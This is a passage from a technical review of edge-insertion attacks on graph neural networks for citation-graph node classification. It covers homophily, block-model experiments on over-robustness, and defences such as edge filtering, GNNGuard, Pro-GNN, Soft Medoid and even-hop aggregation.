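| Average confidence in the partner's predicted class | 99.9% | 76.8% | 99.5% |

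The attack favoured the target's second most likely class but also used others. On Cora, that class received 31% of the inserted edges, compared with about 17% if they had been spread evenly across the six wrong classes. Fang and colleagues conclude that partners from other classes can be more effective. The plain-mean model suggested connecting the target to nodes from a single wrong class, not necessarily the second most likely one. The averages do not show whether each target's edges all went to the same class.

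The low degrees and high confidence are weaker evidence than they seem, because the shortlist selects for both. The shortlist is probably not the only cause of the preference for low degree, because Nettack has no such filter and its partners in the Facebook and patent graphs also had very few links. The analysis covers only homophilous graphs, and Fang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to heterophilous ones.

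### Separating label, words and degree

All these statistics describe edges that an attack selected because they do damage. They show that harmful edges usually cross classes, which doesn't imply that most cross-class edges are harmful. A Cora-ML paper has more than 2,000 possible partners on other topics, and Nettack picks only one for its first insertion. Even if just 50 of them could do harm, the table of Nettack's changes could still show that 100% of inserted edges cross classes. A fair test would use cross-class edges that no attack had selected. Random cross-class edges reduced accuracy on Cora-ML by about a third as much as Nettack did.

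The same holds for attacks on the whole graph. In the revised paper by Liu and colleagues, *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, a GCN had an accuracy of 84.0% on the original Cora-ML. With changes equal to 5% of the edges, accuracy fell to 82.8% under random changes, 82.5% under DICE and 76.2% under Metattack. The difference between random changes and DICE was within the margin of error, so DICE's use of class labels added little or nothing. Many of the random changes probably inserted cross-class edges anyway.

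The effect of linking papers with different vocabulary is harder to isolate, because papers on different topics also tend to use different words. Liu and colleagues tried to limit the role of class by penalising their attack when it lowered homophily. On Cora, the attack with the strictest penalty caused only 40% of the original fall in *h* but 68% of the original loss of accuracy. GCN accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 68.7% under the original attack. In the first version of their paper, they infer that differences between the nodes' features matter as much to the attacker as heterophily.

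A simpler explanation is that a greedy attack makes its best changes first, so the early cross-class edges may cause most of the damage before the penalty takes effect. The homophily figures also look unreliable. Cora's *h* is 0.744 before the attack, well below the usual 0.81. Inserting 5% more edges, all between classes, could lower it only to 0.709, but the table lists 0.702 for the attack without the penalty.

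They also tested the role of words by building a surrogate that keeps each paper's own words separate from the averaged ones, so that the gradients retain more information about how much two papers differ. The resulting attack lowered GCN accuracy on Cora-ML to 68.2%, while the best earlier attack in the comparison lowered it to 74.0%. On Citeseer the two attacks lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, to 55.7% and 55.8%.

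Low degree has the most direct support as a separate factor. The GCN rule gives a low-degree neighbour more weight, and *Structack* found that links between low-degree nodes did more damage even when they were chosen without searching for dissimilar words. But low degree alone cannot determine whether a new link harms or helps the prediction. If the model confidently places a paper with one link in the target's own class, connecting that paper to the target will usually strengthen the correct prediction.

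None of these studies varies one of the three properties while holding the other two fixed. An experiment could do this by linking a target to partners with the same degree and Jaccard similarity, some from its own class and some from another. Citeseer would be a good source of suitable pairs, because papers in its overlapping classes probably share much of their vocabulary.

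## Experiments on generated graphs and on graphs without homophily

A GCN can be accurate on a graph with little homophily, and an attacker can still mislead it there by adding edges. The model depends on a regular relation between a node's class and the classes of its neighbours, and in citation graphs that relation is homophily. In experiments on generated graphs, however, edges inserted within the budgets that many attack studies allow can outweigh the original evidence, so that even the best possible classifier would pick the wrong class.

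### A random graph with known rules

Changing the homophily of a real citation graph also changes its degrees and the texts that its links bring together. In a generated graph, the researcher can set each property separately. The usual generator is the *contextual stochastic block model* (CSBM), which works in three steps:

1. Each node draws a class at random.
2. Each node draws its features from a distribution that belongs to its class. The distributions usually overlap, so features alone do not settle the class.
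3. Each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability p if the two share a class and with probability q if they do not.

Ten papers, five on theory and five on neural networks, form 20 same-topic pairs and 25 cross-topic pairs. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the model produces on average 12 same-topic edges and 2.5 cross-topic edges, so h is about 12/14.5, or 0.83. Swapping p and q gives averages of 2 and 15 edges and an h of about 0.12. In a large graph with two classes of equal size, h is close to p/(p + q).

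The researcher also knows the exact probabilities used to generate the data, and can compute which class is more likely for any node given its features and links. A classifier that always chooses the more likely class is *Bayes optimal*, meaning that no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. Researchers can't compute this optimum for real citation graphs because they don't know the underlying probabilities.

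### How soon added edges change the best answer

Nobody can check an altered graph by eye, whereas anyone can see that an image still shows the same object after an attack changes a few pixels. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used the CSBM to measure how often common attacks change the best answer itself.

They generated two-class graphs of 1,000 nodes with p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%. A node has about 3.2 neighbours in its own class and 0.8 in the other, which matches Cora's average degree and gives an h of 0.81. After training a model, they added one new node to the graph, attacked its links and repeated this 1,000 times. They also varied K, the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the two feature distributions, and generated ten graphs for each value of K.

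The Bayes classifier in this experiment knows the classes of all the other nodes. Its decision depends on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. If the classes are equal in size, the log-odds in favour of a node's true class are

feature evidence + 1.44 × (neighbours in the true class − neighbours in the other class)

The factor 1.44 is the natural logarithm of p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)). At K = 1, the features contribute 0.5 on average, about a third as much as one neighbour. A node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other therefore has log-odds of about 3.4. Two inserted cross-class edges lower them to 0.5, and a third lowers them to −0.9, so the other class becomes the better guess.

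This formula does not include the partner's features or degree. Gosch and colleagues proved that the fastest way to change the Bayes classifier's answer is to add cross-class edges or delete same-class ones, and that any such edge works equally well. Choosing partners carefully, which probably accounts for more than half of Nettack's damage on Cora-ML, exploits the way a GCN weighs a node's neighbours and would not help an attacker further against the Bayes classifier.

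The table gives the accuracy of the Bayes classifier without and with the graph. The last four columns show the percentage of nodes whose predicted class changed after the attacker linked them to a given number of nodes in the other class.

| K | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and graph | 1 edge | 3 edges | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3 | 58.5 | 75.7 | 100 |
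| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

Zügner and colleagues set Nettack's budget at the target node's degree plus two. For a paper with one link, this allows three changes, enough to delete that link and add two false ones, leaving none of the original neighbourhood. In the generated graphs, a budget of this size changed the best answer for nearly every node unless the features were informative. A model that changes its prediction for those nodes is responding appropriately to the altered graph, so the change should not be counted as fragility.

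Small budgets change the best answer less often. One edge changed it for 9% of nodes at K = 1, and for only 14% when the features were almost useless. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one Nettack edge made a GCN misclassify about 30% of its targets on Cora. The two experiments differ in their classes and targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one-edge attacks mostly expose real weaknesses in the model.

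A limit on the total number of changes to the graph does not solve the problem. In Cora, a limit of five per cent of the edges allows 263 changes, and an attacker may concentrate many of them on a few papers.

### Over-robustness

If the best answer changes and the model's prediction stays the same, the usual measure counts the model as robust. Gosch and colleagues call this *over-robustness*. They compare a model with a reference classifier, here the Bayes classifier, and require that the two agree on the original graph. The altered graph is then

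- an *adversarial example* if the reference keeps its answer and the model changes its prediction
- an *over-robust example* if the reference changes its answer and the model keeps its prediction.

Suppose the best answer for a node with four links changes at the third inserted edge, but a GCN keeps its prediction through all four edges in the budget. By the usual measure, the GCN withstands four changes. Only the first two count as useful robustness, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness. The published figures use the same ratio, after dividing each node's count by its degree and averaging over the nodes.

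The main test used a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the other-class nodes with the most similar features. In a citation graph, this would mean linking a theory paper to neural-networks papers that use the vocabulary of theory. With a budget equal to the target's degree and K = 0.5, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. All the GNNs came close to the maximum, which is the over-robustness of a model that ignores the graph and so never changes its prediction. At K = 0.1, that maximum was 43%.

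Under Nettack, the GCN's figure at K = 0.5 fell to 11.4%. The difference shows how much the choice of partner matters to a GCN. The Bayes classifier treats a cross-class partner as equally strong evidence whether its features are familiar or strange. The GCN averages features, so a partner that resembles the target barely changes the target's score. These studies come no closer than this to separating the effect of class from that of features, and features seem to account for most of the effect.

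A GCN uses the known labels to learn its weights, but not when it makes a prediction. *Label propagation* ignores features and spreads the known labels along the edges. When Gosch and colleagues applied it to the GCN's predictions, over-robustness at K = 0.5 fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy. Label propagation also often made the models harder to attack, as long as the graph mattered for the classification.

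They also proved that robustness and accuracy do not conflict when a model classifies one newly added node, because the Bayes classifier is the most accurate and has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. This follows almost directly from using the Bayes classifier as the reference, and it leaves open whether an ordinary GNN can represent that classifier.

Published comparisons of models may still hold after the correction. Ranking the models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as ranking by the corrected measure when the attack was strong, but the order could change considerably when the attack was weak.

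### Good accuracy without homophily

Gosch and colleagues kept p and q fixed, so their experiments do not show what happens as homophily falls. In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) studied how homophily affects accuracy when there is no attacker. They begin with a graph in which every edge joins a blue node, with feature 0, to an orange node, with feature 1. If each node takes the average of its neighbours, every blue node gets a 1 and every orange node gets a 0. The classes have swapped values, so a classifier can still separate them perfectly.

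A GCN can do well if nodes of one class have similar mixtures of neighbours and different classes have different mixtures. Averaging then moves the nodes of each class towards a shared point, and nodes with more neighbours end up closer to it. Homophily is one way to meet this condition, because most of a node's neighbours then belong to its own class.

For a CSBM with two classes, Ma and colleagues worked out when averaging helps. It brings the centres of the two classes closer together, by a factor of |p − q|/(p + q), but it also divides the random spread of the features by the square root of the degree d. The second effect is larger when

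d > (p + q)² / (p − q)²

If p is nine times q, so that h = 0.9, the threshold is 1.56 and two neighbours are enough. The paper gives 1.23, which also means two neighbours are enough. Swapping p and q gives h = 0.1 and the same threshold. If p equals q, no number of neighbours helps, because both classes have the same mixture. The derivation ignores chance variation in how many neighbours of each class a node gets, so the true thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

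Ma and colleagues then made Cora heterophilous by adding cross-class edges in a fixed pattern. Papers in the first class, for example, gained links only to the second and seventh classes, in equal shares. As h fell from 0.81, the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph fell and then rose. At h = 0.25 it was 86%, higher than on the original Cora.

They repeated the experiment with some of the added edges placed at random between classes. With 40% random edges, accuracy on Cora still recovered at low h. When all the added edges were random, accuracy only went down. Accuracy varied widely among the graphs at h = 0.25, so h alone cannot explain how well a GCN performs.

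Patterned edges also did harm, though, while the graph was still mostly homophilous. Reaching h = 0.25 takes roughly 11,800 added edges, more than twice the number in the original Cora graph. An attacker who may change only 5% of the edges never gets near the point where a new pattern replaces the old one, so in practice even patterned cross-class edges only disturb the old pattern.

An edge therefore does harm when it departs from the pattern the model has learned. In a citation graph this is usually a cross-class edge, but in a graph like the blue and orange one it is an edge within a class. Suppose a target with a feature of +1 has four neighbours in the other class, each with a feature of −1, and the model has learned to assign nodes with a negative neighbour average to the target's class. Five inserted edges to nodes in the target's own class raise the average from −1 to +0.11, and the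 model misclassifies the target even though the attack has increased homophily. A GCN also includes the target's own features, which is why the theorem by Zhu and colleagues adds the condition that both nodes have enough links.

The Bayes classifier behaves the same way. With two equal classes, a link to a node in a given class shifts the log-odds towards that class by about ln(h/(1 − h)) in a sparse graph. The shift is 2.2 at h = 0.9, zero at h = 0.5 and −2.2 at h = 0.1. Inserted links can therefore mislead the classifier whenever links are informative about class, whether nodes link mostly to their own class or to the other.

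### Attacks on real heterophilous graphs

A direct test would generate graphs at several values of h and run the same attack on each. Ma and colleagues varied h but did not attack the graphs, while Gosch and colleagues attacked graphs with a fixed h. Real heterophilous graphs provide some of the missing evidence, but they also differ from citation graphs in size, degree and features.

Zhu and colleagues poisoned two such graphs alongside the citation graphs. The Nettack columns below give a GCN's accuracy on the targets, with a budget equal to each target's degree. The Metattack columns give the accuracy of a graph attention network (GAT) on all test nodes, after a number of changes equal to 20% of the number of edges. A GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

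| Graph | h | GCN, clean | GCN, Nettack | GAT, clean | GAT, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.80 | 82.8% | 18.3% | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 72.8% | 20.6% | 73.4% | 48.4% |
| FB100 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 50.4% |
| Snap | 0.13 | 30.6% | 2.2% | 27.3% | 25.0% |

Metattack did much less damage where homophily was low, as the homophily explanation predicts. But the models also had less accuracy to lose. Guessing would score about 50% on FB100, which has two classes, and about 20% on Snap if its five classes were equal in size.

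Nettack was highly effective on all four graphs. FB100 is the most informative case because its h is close to the chance level, so a neighbour's class is almost useless for predicting a node's own. In a block model with this h, a single link would shift the log-odds by only 0.12, so a good classifier would give each link little weight. A GCN still adds up the features of a node's neighbours because the aggregation step is built into it, and an attacker can exploit that step even when it barely helps classification.

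The budget on FB100 was large, about 77 edges for an average node, and that many links to the other class could change even an optimal classifier's answer. However, when Nettack made a single change per target on this graph, half of its edges led to nodes of the target's own true class. If the larger attacks did the same, their links would roughly cancel out for a classifier that knew the true classes, and the GCN's collapse would be due mostly to its own weakness.

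Chameleon and Squirrel, the Wikipedia graphs on which Ngo and colleagues found that one edge can do heavy damage, are a different kind of heterophilous graph. Their links help a GCN classify pages even though their h is low, at 0.23 and 0.22. Ma and colleagues measured a GCN's accuracy at 68.0% on Chameleon and 54.5% on Squirrel, against 48.1% and 31.7% for a network that used only the features. In Chameleon, pages of the same class tend to have a similar mix of classes among their neighbours. In Actor, another heterophilous graph, this mix hardly differs between classes, and the GCN did worse than the features-only network.

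### Similar neighbours instead of similar nodes

In *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024) report that attacks on Squirrel reduced accuracy while raising homophily, whereas attacks on citation graphs lower homophily. They argue that the right quantity to watch is the similarity between two nodes' neighbourhoods.

The rise in h does not show that most of the harmful edges join nodes of the same class. Squirrel's h is 0.22, so inserted edges raise it whenever more than 22% of them join nodes of the same class. Deleting cross-class edges would also raise h.

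The damage was large even for GNNs designed for heterophily, such as GPR-GNN, which learns separate weights for neighbours at different distances. Under Minmax, another attack on the whole graph, GPR-GNN's accuracy on Chameleon fell from 71.0% to 61.5% after changes to 1% of the edges and to 38.4% after changes to 25%. On Squirrel, it fell from 51.3% to 42.5% and 30.5% respectively.

Zhu, Ai and colleagues compared inserted and original edges on Chameleon after Metattack and Minmax. For each edge, they measured the cosine similarity of the two nodes it joins, a score that is higher when two lists of numbers have similar proportions. When they used each node's own features, the two kinds of edge had similar scores, because original edges in this graph also join dissimilar pages. When they used the summed features of each node's neighbours, the inserted edges scored much lower. Features collected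 from nodes two links away gave the same result, but after five or ten rounds of collection the difference disappeared, because repeated averaging makes all nodes look similar.

Neighbour similarity also separated inserted from original edges on Cora, which fits the idea of a learned pattern. Two papers on the same topic tend to have neighbours on that topic, so in a homophilous graph a link between different topics usually joins different neighbourhoods. On Chameleon, linked pages may belong to different classes and still have similar neighbourhoods, so only comparing neighbourhoods picks out the unusual link.

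Zhu, Ai and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why attackers would choose such edges. It expresses a change in the attack's loss as a sum over pairs of nodes, where each term contains the pair's neighbour similarity. They conclude that an attacker gains most by linking dissimilar pairs. The derivation is less convincing than the measurements because it describes how the loss changes when training updates the weights, not when an attacker inserts an edge. The sign of each term also depends on the model's errors on the two nodes, so low similarity does not always favour the attacker.

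The measurements also omit random pairs of nodes. Linked pages often share neighbours, so a randomly placed edge would probably score low, as the inserted edges do. The plots show that neighbour similarity can help detect inserted edges, but not that attackers prefer dissimilar neighbourhoods to other available ones.

### From generated graphs to Cora-ML

The generated graphs match Cora's degree and homophily, but they have two classes instead of seven. This difference matters for the claim that a large budget changes the best answer. In a block model with Cora-ML's average link rates (1.69% within topics and 0.06% between them), one neighbour would shift the log-odds between its topic and another by about 3.4. This is more than twice the shift in the experiment by Gosch and colleagues.

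As in the plain-mean model, seven added links do the most harm when they all lead to one other topic. If a Cora-ML paper has five neighbours on its own topic, the other topic is then two neighbours ahead, and the paper's text would have to make up a difference of 6.7. A concentrated attack can thus change the best answer in Cora-ML too. Random cross-class links are spread over six topics and usually would not change it, so a change in the best answer is less likely to explain the 29 points of accuracy that a GCN lost to them.

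The term "best answer" also needs some care outside a generated graph. Adding false references to a theory paper does not change its class, but it does change what a classifier should conclude if it trusts the links. A classifier that expected false references could reasonably give links less weight. The Bayes classifier in the experiment assumes that the generated graph has not been altered. It also knows every neighbour's class, while Kipf and Welling's GCN had labels for about 5% of the papers in Cora.

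The CSBM also simplifies the network. Most of its nodes have few links, as in real citation graphs, but it does not produce the few very highly cited papers found in real ones. It also places each edge independently, whereas papers on a narrow subject tend to cite one another. Gosch and colleagues ran further tests with a second generator in which well-connected nodes attract more links, although they regard it as a supplement to the CSBM.

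They also attacked a GCN on Cora-ML itself, using a version of the weak attack that links each target only to papers on one other topic. Most predictions stayed the same even after the attack had inserted several times as many links as the target originally had. For papers with one original link, the median number of insertions withstood was more than ten, so the GCN still predicted the original topic when at least ten of the target's neighbours were on the wrong topic and only one was original.

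Nobody can compute the Bayes answer for these papers, so Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most resistant quarter of predictions is over-robust. They suggest that the GCN's known vulnerability comes from the least resistant quarter. Adding label propagation sharply lowered the highest robustness values and left accuracy about the same, which is what we would expect if the GCN had not been using the labels of a paper's new neighbours.

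## Defence experiments that filter edges or change the aggregation

If links to dissimilar papers cause the damage, deleting those links should restore a GCN's accuracy, and replacing the average it takes over neighbours should also help. Defence experiments support both predictions for attacks on single papers, but the published results conflict for attacks on the whole graph. In all these experiments the attackers chose their edges without knowing about the defence, so the figures probably overstate how well each defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

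### Deleting links between papers with no words in common

Wu and colleagues had found that attacks give their targets many neighbours with few or no words in common with them. Their defence is a filter that runs once, before training:

1. For each link, compute the Jaccard similarity of the two papers.
2. Delete the link if the similarity is at or below a threshold. Wu and colleagues set it to 0, so the filter deletes a link only if the papers share no words at all.
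3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

They tested the filter on Citeseer and on a graph they call Cora-ML, which is the same size as Cora. As in the original Nettack experiments, they attacked 40 targets before training. The table gives the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly. FGSM, JSMA and IG-JSMA are gradient attacks. IG-JSMA estimates the effect of a whole edge more accurately by adding up gradients over many intermediate edge strengths.

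| Attack | "Cora-ML", no defence | "Cora-ML", filter | Citeseer, no defence | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5.0% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% |

Under Nettack, the filter raised the number of correct predictions on Cora-ML from 1 to 24 out of 40. Accuracy on the unattacked graphs barely changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. However, Wu and colleagues left out runs with unusually low accuracy (75% or less on Cora-ML) before averaging, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the filter makes bad runs more common.

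The model and the training method stayed the same, so the recovery must come from the deleted links. Deleting links at random works less well. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier defence that did this during training and made attacks only slightly less successful. Together, these results are fairly direct evidence that links between papers with no shared words cause much of Nettack's damage.

The other 16 targets remained misclassified with the filter. The filter keeps an inserted link if the two papers share even one word, and it cannot restore genuine links that the attacker deleted. The average margin also recovered only partly. It was 0.69 before the attack, −0.84 after Nettack and 0.24 after Nettack with the filter.

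Shared words are only a rough guide to topic. Gu, Li and Chen (2022), in *Are All Edges Necessary?*, compared several ways of scoring links, including one based on the topics that a GCN predicts. This score measures how far apart two linked papers' topic probabilities are by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. With two topics, papers with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a total divergence of about 3.5, while papers with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have one of 0.08.

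The predictions come from a model trained on the attacked graph, so they are unreliable at first. Gu and colleagues therefore delete a few edges, retrain the model, and delete more as its predictions improve. They also include the similarity of the papers' words in the score, in case the predictions are poor. This repeated filter gave the best accuracy under most of the attacks they tried, especially strong ones. That fits the finding that harmful edges join papers with different predicted classes, even when their true classes are the same.

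### Lower weights and a learned graph

GNNGuard, which Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik published in 2020, compares the current representations of linked papers in each layer and gives similar neighbours more weight. Suppose a paper has three neighbours with a similarity of 0.40 each and an inserted neighbour with a similarity of 0.04. Dividing each similarity by the total of 1.24 gives the inserted neighbour about 3% of the weight, compared with 25% in a plain mean. GNNGuard also sets very small weights to zero.

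Pro-GNN, from Wei Jin and colleagues in the same year, learns a cleaned graph and the weights of a GCN at the same time. The cleaned graph has to stay close to the attacked one and give good predictions for the labelled papers. Three penalties shape it further:

- a penalty on the number and strength of links
- a penalty on links between papers with different features
- a penalty on the *rank* of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows.

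The rank penalty uses the fact that papers in the same group tend to link to the same papers. If every paper in each of two separate groups links to every member of its own group, including itself, the adjacency matrix has two different rows and a rank of 2. Adding one link between the groups raises the rank to 4. A simpler defence, GCN-SVD, uses the same idea without learning a graph. It breaks the matrix into patterns by singular value decomposition and keeps only the strongest.

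Zhu and colleagues tested all three defences against poisoning and averaged the Nettack results over three sets of targets. As before, Nettack's budget for each target was equal to the target's degree, and Metattack's budget was 20% of the edges.

| Model | Cora targets, no attack | Cora targets, Nettack | Citeseer targets, Nettack | All Cora test papers, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 32.0% |
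| GCN-SVD | 75.6% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 47.8% |
| Pro-GNN | 79.4% | 48.9% | 32.8% | 45.1% |
| GNNGuard | 77.2% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 74.2% |

GNNGuard recovered about 60% of the accuracy that the GCN lost to Nettack on Cora, and more under Metattack. It was the strongest defence on citation graphs in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. Pro-GNN helped less, although it also penalises links between dissimilar papers. Its penalty may not distinguish similar from dissimilar papers well when texts are short. In its simplest form, the penalty on a link grows with the number of words that appear in only one of the two papers. If each paper has 20 words, sharing four words instead of none only reduces that number from 40 to 32.

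Pro-GNN also needs a weight for every pair of papers, which makes about 8 million for Cora-ML and 29 billion for ogbn-arxiv.

### Replacing the mean with a median

A defence can also combine the neighbours in a way that limits the influence of any one of them, so it doesn't have to identify the bad neighbour as a filter does. Suppose a paper has four genuine neighbours with values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 on some feature, and an attacker inserts a fifth. The table shows the result for different inserted values. Its last column uses the Soft Medoid, a compromise between the mean and the median.

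| Inserted value | Mean | Median | Soft Medoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| −10 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| −1,000 | −199.2 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Each of the five values has a weight of one fifth in the mean, so an attacker can move the mean as far as they like by inserting one extreme value. The median is the middle value after sorting. Any inserted value below 0.8 is sorted to the bottom, so the median is 0.9 however low that value is. To move the median without limit, the attacker has to supply at least half of the values.

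A paper's representation contains many numbers, and a model can take the median of each one separately. The result may be a combination that no real neighbour has. A *medoid* avoids this by choosing the neighbour with the smallest total distance to all the others, but it throws away the information in the rest. Simon Geisler, Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann designed the Soft Medoid in 2020 to keep more of it. It is a weighted average in which neighbour *i* gets a weight proportional to

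exp( −(1/T) Σ_j ‖x_j − x_i‖ )

where x_i is the neighbour's vector, the sum is its total distance to the others, and T controls how strict the weighting is. A very small T gives nearly the medoid, and a very large T gives nearly the mean. The table uses T = 1. When the inserted value is −10, its total distance is 44, while those of the genuine neighbours are between 11.5 and 12. The inserted neighbour therefore gets almost no weight, and the four genuine ones share the rest.

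Zhu and colleagues combined the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, which adds weighted links to more distant papers so that each average includes more values. This raised the GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 18.3% to 40.0% on Cora and from 20.6% to 33.9% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the unattacked Cora targets fell from 82.8% to 77.8%. Under Metattack, the combination did no better than the plain GCN on Cora (29.7% against 32.0%), though it was about six percentage points more accurate on Citeseer. The experiment does not separate the effect of the Soft Medoid from that of diffusion.

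The Nettack budget probably explains why the gains are modest. It allows up to d insertions for a paper with d links. If all the paper's original neighbours are on its own topic, they and the paper itself supply d + 1 of the 2d + 1 values after d insertions, a bare majority. A single original neighbour on another topic removes that majority. A robust average then cannot distinguish the genuine group from the inserted one, whereas GNNGuard can still compare each neighbour with the paper itself.

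### Keeping a paper's own words separate

An attacker who changes only links leaves the target's own words unchanged. However, a GCN sums these words with the neighbours' features, so their share shrinks with every inserted neighbour. Zhu and colleagues argue that a GNN should handle a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. Researchers first introduced this design to improve accuracy on heterophilous graphs.

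Their Theorem 3 keeps the setup of Theorem 1 and compares two linear models with two layers each. In the first, each layer takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours. In the second, each layer computes

α × (the node's own features) + (1 − α) × (the mean of its neighbours' features)

and then applies the learned weights. The theorem says that if homophily is above chance and α is greater than 1/(1 + d_a), where d_a is the partner's degree, then any single change that raises the attack loss raises it less in the second model. For a partner with 50 links, α only has to exceed 0.02. But attackers prefer partners with very few links, and for a partner with one link, α has to exceed 0.5.

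In the plain-mean example with four like neighbours and one unlike neighbour, one cross-class insertion lowered the score from 0.667 to 0.429. With α = 0.5, the same insertion lowers the score only from 0.8 to 0.667. Further insertions push the neighbours' mean towards −1, but the score never drops below zero, so the attacker cannot change the prediction.

This protection depends on the paper's own text indicating the correct class. The theorem assumes that it does. If the text is instead misleading and the target's own feature is −1, the plain mean is (−1 + 3)/6, or 0.33, and the model still classifies the paper correctly because its neighbours outweigh its own feature. With α = 0.5, the score is −0.2 and the model misclassifies the paper even without an attack.

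Real models learn how to balance the two sources. In each layer, GraphSAGE concatenates a node's own representation with the mean of its neighbours' and learns separate weights for the two. H2GCN keeps the node's own representation and the one from each later layer, then concatenates them all at the end. CPGNN starts from predictions based on each paper's text and learns which classes tend to link to which. APPNP also starts from such predictions, then repeatedly mixes them with the neighbours' predictions, adding back some of the original each time. In Zhu and colleagues' results table, "SVD" marks models that use the same low-rank version of the graph as GCN-SVD.

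| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Nettack | PubMed, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 5.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 38.9% | 27.2% | 44.4% |
| CPGNN | 81.7% | 47.2% | 40.6% | 60.0% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 58.3% | 56.1% | 79.4% |
| H2GCN-SVD | 74.4% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 86.1% |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2% | 71.7% | 67.8% | 81.1% |
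| No edges | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 86.1% |

Under attack on Cora, H2GCN was twice as accurate as the GCN, and it was no less accurate on the unattacked graph. But Nettack still cut its accuracy by more than half. Two other models with the same design, GPR-GNN and FAGCN, reached only 21.7% and 26.1% under attack on Cora, so the design alone does not guarantee much robustness. Results varied by several points between the three sets of targets, so small differences in the table mean little.

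Low-rank filtering and separating a node's own embedding from its neighbours' seem to address different parts of the problem. On Cora, switching from a GCN to GraphSAGE added 18 points under Nettack, and the SVD step added 35 points to the GCN. GraphSAGE-SVD gained 53 points, the sum of the two gains, but accuracy on the unattacked graph fell by five to six points.

### A classifier without edges

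The last row of the table shows a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper from its words alone, so changing the links cannot affect it. Under Nettack, the MLP beat every GNN that Zhu and colleagues tested on Citeseer and tied with the best on PubMed. On Cora, it beat GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and the Soft Medoid, so ignoring the graph worked better under this attack than using it with any of these three defences.

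The comparison differs under Metattack, which spreads its changes over the whole graph. On Cora, CPGNN and GNNGuard kept about 74% accuracy, ten points more than the MLP. Many papers still have mostly genuine neighbours after such an attack, and a good defence can use them.

Without an attack, the MLP is less accurate than the GCN, and the gap depends on the text and the number of labels. With 10% of the papers in the training set, the gap was 19 points over all the Cora test papers. With 60%, it was 12 points on Cora, 6 on Citeseer and only 2 on PubMed, according to *EvenNet* by Lei, Wang and colleagues. If enough labels are available, there is therefore little reason to risk an edge attack on PubMed by using the GCN.

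Better text features would probably shift this balance further. All these models use word lists, in which "neural net" and "deep learning" share no entries. A language model can turn an abstract into a vector that reflects its meaning, which should make the edge-free classifier more accurate and reduce what the links add. These vectors could also improve the filters, since two papers on the same subject would look similar even if they used different terms. The filters would still miss an inserted link to a paper on another topic with similar text.

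### Using only even-hop neighbours

Lei and colleagues keep the edges but ignore direct neighbours. Their model, EvenNet, combines a paper's own features with those of papers two steps away, four steps away and so on. It computes

w₀ X′ + w₁ P² X′ + w₂ P⁴ X′ + …

Here X′ contains the papers' features after an ordinary neural network transforms them, P is a degree-weighted adjacency matrix without links from papers to themselves, and the numbers w are learned. The formula has no odd powers of P, which would bring in papers one or three steps away.

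The idea of using two-step neighbours comes from the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. With two classes and a homophily of h, a random two-step path ends in the class where it started with probability of about h² + (1 − h)², which is 0.68 for both h = 0.8 and h = 0.2. If an attacker lowered h from 0.8 to 0.2, most direct neighbours would be in the other class, but the two-step neighbours would be as informative as before.

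The symmetry weakens with more classes, because two cross-class steps often end in a third class. If cross-class links spread evenly over Cora's seven classes, the probability that two steps end in the starting class is 0.65 for h = 0.8 but 0.15 for h = 0.2, which is about chance level. EvenNet's theoretical advantage on citation graphs is therefore smaller than the two-class argument suggests.

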